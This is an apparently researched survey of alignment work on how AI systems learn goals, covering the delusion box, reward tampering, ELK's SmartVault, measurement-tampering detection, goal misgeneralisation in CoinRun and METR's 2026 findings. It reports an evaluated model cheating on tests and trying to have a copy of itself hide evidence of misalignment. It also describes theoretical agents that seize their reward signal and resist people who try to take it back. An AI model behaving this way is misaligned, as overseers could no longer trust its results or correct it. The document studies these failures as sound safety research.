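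Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, doubts that the goal people want is generally the simpler one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught" first, because people visibly react when they catch someone misleading them. If he is right, a preference for simple goals doesn't protect against serious failures such as a system learning only to avoid getting caught.

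### Whether the order of training protects the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to a reward, whereas the argument so far has treated learning as a choice between hypotheses based on fit and simplicity. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a trash can. The robot's network is processing the trash, the can and the movements of its arm at that moment, so the reward strengthens the computations that produced the action. It can't strengthen a plan to get the button pressed if the network has never formed one. Turner sees no more reason to expect such a plan early in training than to expect one about the blue walls of the room.

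He also does not accept that training must produce reward seekers because it selects for high reward. Like Soares, he points to evolution, which selected for reproduction without producing creatures that aim at it. He adds that training selects equally for whatever accompanies reward during training. If the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

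Applied to the bridge builder, this would mean that the agent came to value bridges before it had any notion of its own training set. Once it understood how training worked, it would have a reason to resist any change that made it value labels, because the change would lead it to build fewer bridges.

That protection depends on the agent acquiring its goal first. In model-utility learning the world model comes first, so the system may already represent cameras, labellers and training sets when it starts to learn a goal. The design also retrains the classifier on the original labels when the world model changes, and the new classifier may inherit nothing from the old one. Developers of language models follow a similar order, training on large amounts of text before using rewards. Turner says he had not yet tried to analyse that case.

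In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the post to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment. Others disagree with him even about those methods. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A method that does no planning can still train a network that plans, and that network might plan for reward.

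If Turner is right, good fit alone is no reason to expect the recorded-cases goal, or to expect the intended one. Turner predicts that agents will pursue some aspect of whatever went along with reward in training. Both a standing bridge and a camera image of one fit that description.

### Correcting desires too much or too little

Byrnes presents the choice of when to stop training a goal as a dilemma. He imagines a future AI designed somewhat like a brain, in which one learning algorithm keeps improving the world model and another keeps adjusting the desires to match a reward function. The longer the second algorithm runs, the better the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes and odd cases. He calls this over-sculpting. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the system may end up wanting to force people to give good feedback. Demski's recorded-cases goal is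 the same extreme for labels, since it fits them perfectly, including the mistakes.

Designers could stop adjusting the desires at some point and let the world model go on learning. Stopping early is a standard remedy for ordinary overfitting, because a network tends to learn the real pattern before the noise. Byrnes thinks this is too crude for desires, because if the system learns "don't get caught" before "don't be misleading", it has the wrong desire from the first update, and stopping early preserves it.

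Byrnes finds it more promising to block some updates and allow others, as a person does by avoiding cigarettes for fear of addiction. He hypothesizes that the brain handles compassion in a similar way. People would learn it from others who are physically present, and the learning would pause when nobody is there, so getting away with harm to an absent person wouldn't train it away. A comparable rule for the bridge builder would be to adjust its goal only on cases that someone had inspected on site. That would keep many fakes out of the training data, but the recorded-cases reading would still fit the data, since inspected cases are recorded too.

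Under-sculpting, or adjusting the desires too little, also carries risks. The desires that remain may depend on the order of the system's experiences or even on a random seed. Byrnes worries more about what he calls concept extrapolation. Suppose the designers find the concept "human flourishing" inside the system, make it strongly desirable and then limit further changes. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and in unfamiliar situations these conflict. Byrnes gives a mild example using another such concept, corrigibility, which is roughly the willingness to accept human correction. Talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some of its associations well and others badly.

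A person who meets such a case keeps thinking about it and consults their own sense of what is good. Byrnes argues that the word "flourishing" seems clear to us because we do this without noticing, and that an AI without human social instincts couldn't do it. A reader of the post replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they got from human writing and later training. Byrnes had partly answered this in a footnote, which says that strange science-fiction scenarios aren't really new to a language model because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. The exchange leaves open how a model would handle something that no human text resembles.

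### When the world model changes

A precise goal can fail in the same way as a vague one. Soares imagines programmers who want a system to produce diamond. They use an atomic model of physics, so they label each training outcome by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. Later the system discovers nuclear physics. Its new world model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

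Suppose the system assigns 99.9999 per cent probability to the nuclear model. In that model, the tool counts zero diamond for every plan, so all plans tie. The system would still act, choosing its plan by the remaining one-in-a-million chance that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere. It might ignore a seam of real diamond and use its resources to search for a kind of atom that doesn't exist.

The system needs a way to work out that nuclei with six protons are what the programmers meant by carbon. Soares calls this problem ontology identification and credits de Blanc (2011) with introducing it. An ontology here is the set of basic things a model assumes to exist. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses "ontological crisis" for the moment when an agent finds that its model, or even its goal, relied on an ontology that differs from the real world's.

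Demski considers it an advantage of model-utility learning that the system can respond by retraining its goal classifier. It goes back to the original recordings, describes them in terms of the new model, and looks for a rule that fits the old labels. The samples labelled as diamond now appear as lattices of six-proton nuclei, so a rule that identifies such lattices would fit. Soares suggested much the same in 2015, but thought that making it precise would take new ideas. People rarely think in terms of atoms, so the system would also have to find the level of description at which a label applies.

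Retraining could also lead the classifier to learn the recorded-cases goal, because each round selects again among all the rules that fit the labels, and a better world model will usually represent the labelling more accurately too. The designers therefore face Byrnes's dilemma in Demski's design as well, since a system they don't retrain may become unable to find carbon, while retraining may teach it to track the labels instead.

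### Goals that refer to a person's own world model

Soares's programmers at least knew what they meant by "diamond". *The Pointers Problem*, another post by Wentworth, is about translating between a human's world model and an AI's. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they don't observe directly but infer from what they see and hear. In a statistical model, such inferred quantities are called latent variables, and Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of them.

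Demski represents a person as an ideal agent with a utility function u(X), where X is all the variables in the person's world model. Much of X is unknown to the person, so they can't compute u(X) and instead choose the action with the highest expected value, E[u(X)], given what they have observed. But they want u(X) itself to be high. For example, someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want that friend to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

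An AI that learns only from people's judgements may learn their estimate of something instead of the thing they are estimating, as in Soares's example of the friend in hiding. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show news coverage of mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news. Labellers who judge bridges from photographs could mislead a goal classifier in the same way, because a bridge with a hidden crack looks like a sound one.

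Telling the AI to satisfy the real values of the variables and disregard the person's estimates may not work, because some of the variables may not correspond to anything real. A person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, and if there are none, the AI has no fact to act on. The AI can't simply adopt the person's world model, since that model may predict badly. But if it uses only its own, the things the person cares about may not appear in it.

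Wentworth thinks some concepts pose less of a problem than "ghost". An AI with a very different world model could still notice that trees follow a recurring pattern, because studying one tree helps to predict others. The same is probably true of bridges, so the bridge builder example makes the problem look easier than it is for goals such as fairness or a good life.

Some researchers are trying to find such patterns directly inside a model. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a simulated grid of cells in which small shapes called gliders move across the grid. The method is meant to identify the gliders by searching for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output. ARC says the same ideas would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum physics. If this works, designers will have something to refer to, but they will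 still have to make it the agent's goal.

Demski suggests having people judge made-up situations, some set in worlds where nobody records or labels anything, so that the intended goal and the recorded-cases goal give different answers. The system would then have to describe states of its world model in terms people understand, which again requires a translation between the two models.

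## Agents that aim at their sensor readings: the delusion box and the SmartVault

The world matters to an agent with a sensor-level goal only as a source of readings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what such an agent would do if it could produce the readings itself. They imagined a delusion box, a device that every observation passes through on its way from the rest of the environment to the agent. With each action, the agent can send the box a program that changes the observations it receives.

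### Which agents use the delusion box

Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The agents use the same formula to choose actions but differ in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A high reward, which reaches it as part of each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
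| Goal seeker | A particular series of observations, the sooner the better | Produces that series |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a series it can predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement learner, let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, because the reward will be 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes that the agent would get the full reward if the box didn't exist. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that would otherwise get 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure the box exists, and one that would otherwise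 get 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 per cent sure.

The goal seeker may need much less confidence that the box exists, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If honest work would take ten steps and the box can produce the right observations in three, the agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 128.

The knowledge seeker avoids constant use of the box because watching the output of its own program would teach it little about the rest of the environment. It isn't much of a remedy, though, because its designers can't give it a task such as building a bridge. The other three agents use the box because their success depends only on their observations. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results but don't formally prove them.

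An agent that already gets full reward from its delusion box may still be dangerous, because it may act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and considered a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a program that always receives a reward of 0. The reinforcement learner then gets full reward exactly when its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that seeks only to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

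### Utility defined on a learned model

Hibbard (2012) answered in *Model-based Utility Functions* that people don't usually behave like this. He can't see his dogs as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs, not about what he sees. Watching a film doesn't mislead him about the dogs, because he takes what he sees as information about a make-believe world.

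Hibbard's agent works in the same way. It first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then considers each way z in which the hidden parts of the environment might have developed, and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The history must include actions as well as observations so that the agent can learn which of its actions interfere with what it observes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the utility function must take the whole history as input at every step, because the model depends on all of it.

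In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can see the switch unless it turns on a delusion box, and it scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. With the box off, it is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average score of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it can't see the switch and has to guess. An agent scored on predicting its next observation instead could set the box to show one position forever and always be right.

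| What the agent has to guess | Average score with the box off | Average score with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| Its next observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The real position of the switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's agent leaves the delusion box off because it needs the information its sensors provide. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer gain anything from observing. Losing this reason to observe is harmless in itself, because the agent would still be aiming at the real switch.

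A larger limit is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they care about and rely on the agent to find the part of its model that fits. In the example, "the environment variable that is observed" fits exactly one thing. Hibbard also mentions a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which would require the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. He assumes that an algorithm for this exists, and accepts that it may find nothing. He also gives two worked examples but does not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid self-delusion. Model-utility learning, the design in Demski's bridge builder, replaces the written description with labelled cases, but designers still need a way to get the agent from the labels to the right part of its model.

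The approach also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For instance, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply for errors with quick and visible consequences. But two models can predict the agent's observations equally well and still differ on what causes them, and then no observation would ever reveal the error.

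In 2016 Taylor and colleagues listed the general problem, which they called "generalizable environmental goals", among the field's open questions. They asked how to build systems that robustly pursue goals about the state of the environment rather than about their sensory data. Hibbard's answer covers the case where designers already have a description that identifies the right part of the agent's model.

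### Whether reward means the world or the signal

An agent that learns its goal from rewards has no such description. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that such an agent, if advanced enough, will face an ambiguity in its evidence that leads it to interfere with the reward.

Suppose an inspector scores a bridge every day, and a cable carries the score to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the state of the bridge or by the number that comes through the cable. The two have always matched, so the record fits both explanations. An agent that plans well could test them by making the two differ for one day. If it sends itself a high number when no bridge is standing, it receives a high reward, which refutes the bridge explanation. No test can refute the other explanation, because the reward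 is whatever number arrives. Cohen and colleagues say the agent may conclude that the designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward, which no observation can refute. Similarly, no new label can refute the recorded-cases reading.

A small calculation shows why an agent might run the test even if it thinks the signal explanation unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a day, and a false signal earns 1 if reward depends only on the signal and 0 if it depends on the bridge. Let p be the probability of the signal explanation and T the number of days for which the agent plans. Honest work throughout is worth 0.6T. Testing on the first day, and then doing whatever pays better, is worth

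pT + (1 − p) × 0.6(T − 1)

If an agent plans one day ahead, testing is worthwhile for it only if p is above 60 per cent. With ten days the threshold falls to 13 per cent, and with 1,000 days to about 0.15 per cent. This is one reason to limit how far ahead an agent plans, a remedy known as myopia. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilization (picking at random from the better actions instead of taking the best), risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, and have concerns about all five.

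Once the agent has learned that the signal alone is enough to meet its goal, it has an incentive to take control of the signal and stop anyone from taking it back, much like the reinforcement learner that becomes a survival agent. In an article about the paper for The Decoder, the researchers write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's continued survival.

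That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The agent thinks of possible explanations for its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It weighs what an experiment costs against what it might gain, and acts accordingly.
- It does not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- The experiment is cheap.
- Some course of action open to the agent would give it control of the signal.
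- It can defeat the people who try to stop it.

The assumption about available actions fails for a system that can do very little. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* acknowledges this, but notes that internet access would make many complex actions available.

Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target, which conflicts with this whole account. On Turner's view, a trained agent need not treat its rewards as evidence about a goal or care where they come from. Cohen and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for agents that explicitly infer a goal and plan for it, and applies less to trained networks that may do neither. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists Turner's argument among the questions for its interview with Cohen.

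Wentworth's claim that networks may have simple representations of human concepts is relevant to the assumption about bias. In the calculation above, an agent that plans for 1,000 days would not run the test if the bridge explanation started out about ten bits simpler than the signal explanation. Ten bits is a small advantage, but the advantage the designers need grows by 3.3 bits with each tenfold increase in the horizon. A fault in the cable could also reveal which explanation is correct, even if the agent never runs the test.

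### The SmartVault

An agent that doesn't plan for reward can go wrong in a similar way if people train it on what they can see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A predictor takes footage from the vault's camera and a possible series of actions, and outputs a prediction of the video the camera will record next. Another network, trained on human judgements, rates the predicted video. A search then picks the actions whose video gets the best rating.

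The SmartVault rates futures with its current model of human judgement, which solves the easy problem of wireheading. But it rates a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe.

More cameras or a guard who goes in to look would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on either. A capable enough system might get around any set of sensors, and a guard's report is in effect another sensor reading.

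"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using information the predictor already has. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something in its calculations must represent why. Designers could attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train the reporter on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

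Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
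|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a robber in plain view | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| A robber leaves with the diamond in plain view | no | "no" | "no" |
| Someone tampers with the camera, and people can tell | no | "no" | "no" |
| Someone tampers with the camera in a way no person could detect | no | "no" | "yes" |

People can label only the first three situations, and neither reporter makes errors on those. Training compares reporters by their errors on labelled cases, so it favours neither. The human simulator corresponds to the "whatever people would label" reading of the bridge-builder's examples. If some labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator, just as it would favour that reading.

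Designers could look for cases in which appearance and truth differ but someone still knows the truth. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the case. In these cases, a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would make errors that the direct translator avoids, but one that simulates an unusually thorough observer would not. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an ordinary observer happens to think of others. The thorough observer checks all 100 and finds the right one, but would still be fooled by a plan that no human could understand.

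Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the labellers AI assistance, and having them adopt whatever beliefs best predict the videos. They conclude that neither is enough in the worst case, because the predictor may represent events in terms that match no human concept. This remaining obstacle is ontology identification, which Soares illustrated with diamond and nuclear physics.

When the training data fit more than one kind of reporter, designers can try to make training favour one of them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance with changes in the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses this state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider after seeing the video. Its answers vary as required, but they carry no extra information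 about the diamond.

These counterexamples describe possible failures without estimating how often they would occur. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can think of one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that will still work on systems more capable than people. They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

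An experiment with language models supports part of that hope. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But the researchers had introduced the errors themselves and knew the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes would work in situations that nobody understands.

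### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the SmartVault's conditions. It uses "measurement tampering" for cases where a system makes several measurements indicate a good outcome that has not occurred. Each of its four datasets has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where sometimes every measurement falsely indicates success. A detector learns from the texts and the measurements but never sees the true labels of the untrusted cases. The researchers use those labels only to score detectors, to choose which methods to feature in the paper, and to train a classifier whose performance serves as an upper bound for comparison.

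As in the pneumonia study, a detector's score is the chance that it rates a random genuine success above a random false one. The detectors build on language models, most of which the researchers had first trained to predict the measurements. The table gives those models' scores at predicting whether all the measurements would indicate success, because a model that can't predict this probably doesn't represent the truth behind the measurements either.

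| Dataset | Measurements | Score for predicting the measurements | How the detectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs that may remove a "diamond" from a "vault" | Three properties of the vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 0.91 | The best method beat the baselines but stayed far from the ceiling |
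| Instructions for rewriting a text if it meets certain conditions | Three features of the rewritten text | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Programs that may or may not do what a description requires | Results of test cases | 0.80 | No method clearly beat the simplest baselines |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well the best methods do on the diamond programs. They write in their summary that four methods come close to the ceiling, but in their discussion of the same results they write that none does.

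The method that did best on the stories and the rewritten texts looks for disagreement between measurements. If one measurement shows that the diamond is safe and two show that it is gone, someone may have tried to tamper with them and only partly succeeded. The method trains a probe to recognise what such cases have in common, then applies it to cases where all the measurements agree. The SmartVault's labels could not be used this way, because each was a single overall judgement.

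Other methods rely on different guesses about how tampering shows up inside a model. One trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that false successes will look stranger than genuine ones. Another removes the direction in the model's internal activity encoding "all measurements report success", so that a probe trained on the trusted cases has to rely on something else. On the stories, probes trained on trusted cases without any such adjustment scored well below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rank false successes above genuine ones.

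Roger and colleagues consider the diamond programs their least realistic dataset. They say that only the dataset about program correctness is close to a problem developers will soon face, and their methods failed on it. A program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, and its success may not look unusual. The researchers note, though, that this dataset contains no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, so it may be unfair to methods that look for such evidence. They also used fixed examples, so no system was trying to avoid detection.

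### Language-model agents that satisfy the check

By 2026, evaluators of language-model agents had to deal with false successes in their own results. That June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software.

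Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. GPT-5.6 cheated so often that how METR counted those runs determined the result.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
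| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the runs that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation for the model also acknowledges cheating on tasks.

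These runs show that a capable agent will sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task as intended. The model changed what its evaluators measured, which resembles the SmartVault's fake diamond. It did not change what it observed itself, so these runs are not delusion boxes in Ring and Orseau's sense.

The runs in which models cheated don't show which goal the model has learned. It may aim at high scores, or at passing whatever test it can find. Or it may have no such aim and just repeat a kind of step that earned reward in training. METR's definition covers forbidden strategies as well as bugs, so some runs might come from a model that aimed at a working solution and ignored a rule on the way. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. This could be because the model partly misunderstands what its users will accept. But a model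 that aimed at high scores might also respond to wording, for example if a stern warning made detection seem more likely.

The model's attempts to conceal misbehaviour are harder to explain as misunderstanding. METR noted such attempts in its own observations and in incidents that OpenAI had shared with it. In some of these incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Concealment suggests that the model had some representation of what people would object to. But concealment would be useful for almost any goal that people would object to, so it doesn't identify the goal either. METR designed its tests to measure capability, not alignment, and did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

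METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would be more worried if a later model showed far less of this behaviour, because that model might only have learned to avoid getting caught, as in Byrnes's example. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

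## CoinRun: agents that learn the wrong goal from training levels

Experimenters can move one object in a simple video game to test which goal an agent has learned. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on thousands of them and then face new ones. A character starts at the far left of each level and a coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

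The designers want the agent to get the coin. But the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that just heads right earns the same reward.

### What the agents did when the coin moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. A revised version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), reports that this happened consistently across ten random seeds. It calls this failure goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

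Langosco and colleagues show how often this happened only in a graph. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it while crossing a level from left to right. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent of levels. The trained agent may have done 3.63 percentage points better just because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

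Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent hit the visible coin more often than that, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

The researchers also trained agents on sets of levels in which a small share had a randomly placed coin. When the share was just 2 per cent, the agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. Like the photograph of a tank in bright sunshine, these levels help because they are the only ones on which the two goals give different results. But 2 per cent of 100,000 levels would be 2,000 levels, which is a lot of counterexamples for designers to think of if they don't already know what the agent is getting wrong.

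The share needed also depends on the game. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When the experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

### Telling skill from goal

An agent that scores badly on new levels may have lost its skill, or it may still be skilled but pursuing a different goal. Koch and colleagues say that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. They don't assume that the goal is explicitly represented anywhere in the network.

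Langosco and colleagues turn this into a comparison of two explanations for the path τ that an agent takes. On the first explanation, the agent is pursuing some reward function R. On the second, it is a "device" d, a fixed rule that responds to inputs without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the goals or devices it allows:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | R) × P(R)

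p_device(τ) = Σ_d P(τ | d) × P(d)

An agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward on the test levels is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. The researchers checked this definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths led straight to the square where the goal had been before the researchers moved it, and others wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. Both kinds miss the new goal, but only the straight paths look like those of an agent pursuing a goal.

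This shows that the agent has a goal, but it is not entirely clear which one. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to move towards a tall wall. Further experiments suggested that "move right" better described its actions. However, the network had two outputs, one that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the second had learned to assign high value to a location, the end of the level. Designers who inspected only these estimates would therefore have got a slightly wrong idea of what the agent would do.

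Sometimes the training data don't determine the right generalisation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so this preference came from the network and the way it learned.

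### When the reward is correct and visible

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a misspecified one. A goal is misspecified if the reward doesn't capture what the designers want. CoinRun rewards the agent if and only if it gets the coin, so its reward is correct.

The CoinRun agent got no sign during the test levels that it was doing badly until it had missed its reward, which might excuse its failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent without that excuse, because it could observe its rewards as they came in. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, and it received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent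 learned to follow it.

The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the bot around the whole course while its total reward kept falling. It could have noticed the first negative reward, left the bot and tried other spheres. Even standing still would have earned it more reward. It had learned to follow its partner, although no one had ever rewarded it for following as such.

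When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Shah and colleagues count that as a loss of capability, because the agent no longer did anything coherent. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They judge this by whether a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task, a test they call provisional.

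### Learning several goals and asking which is meant

If two goals fit the training levels, designers could have the system learn both and then ask a person which is the intended one. This requires a way to keep the system from learning the easier goal twice.

Diversify and Disambiguate, a method by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), trains one network with several outputs, each acting as a separate classifier. All the classifiers must fit the training labels. The method also penalises mutual information between their predictions on new, unlabelled data, a measure of how much one classifier's prediction reveals about another's.

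Suppose two classifiers have to recognise a successful CoinRun position. In every training image of a successful position, the character is at both the coin and the right-hand end of the level. In some of the new images, the character is at only one of the two.

| New image | "At the coin" | "At the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is at the right-hand end, and so is the character | yes | yes |
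| The character has reached a coin halfway along | yes | no |
| The character has passed the coin and reached the end | no | yes |
| The character is on its way | no | no |

If the four kinds of image are equally common, knowing one classifier's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. If both classifiers had learned "at the right-hand end", each answer would determine the other, and the mutual information would be one bit. The penalty therefore pushes the classifiers towards different rules. A person can then rule out one of the classifiers by labelling an image from the second or third row.

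The penalty has weaknesses that this simple example doesn't show. A classifier that answered arbitrarily on the new images would also share no information with the other, so the penalty can't ensure that either rule is meaningful. If coins in the new levels were still usually near the right-hand end, the two sensible rules would be correlated, and the penalty would discourage learning both. Someone also has to provide new data in which the rules disagree.

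Aligned AI, the company behind Armstrong and colleagues' paper, has a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). Concept extrapolation means safely extending the concepts an agent learned in training to new situations. In one of the company's demonstrations, the labelled pictures showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. Bar colour is much easier for a network to learn than facial expression, but the company says ACE found both rules. A reader asked how anyone could know that the choice was between expression and colour. A smiling face with a blue bar would separate those two, but it wouldn't separate expression from, for example, the curve of one line in the picture.

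### Aligned AI's claim to have solved CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to CoinRun. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly right and saving the images it saw in the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward in these levels. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for reaching the coin.

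The researchers then built two agents. The "prudent" one maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other, a person compared two images, each scoring highly on a different candidate, and picked the coin. That agent trained on the new levels for another 100,000 steps, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
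| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement because they count only each agent's lead over the simple program, which rose from 3.63 points to 16.20. The agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. They don't report a score for an agent trained on the new levels with the true reward, so it is hard to tell how many of these failures come from learning the wrong goal and how many from the difficulty of the levels.

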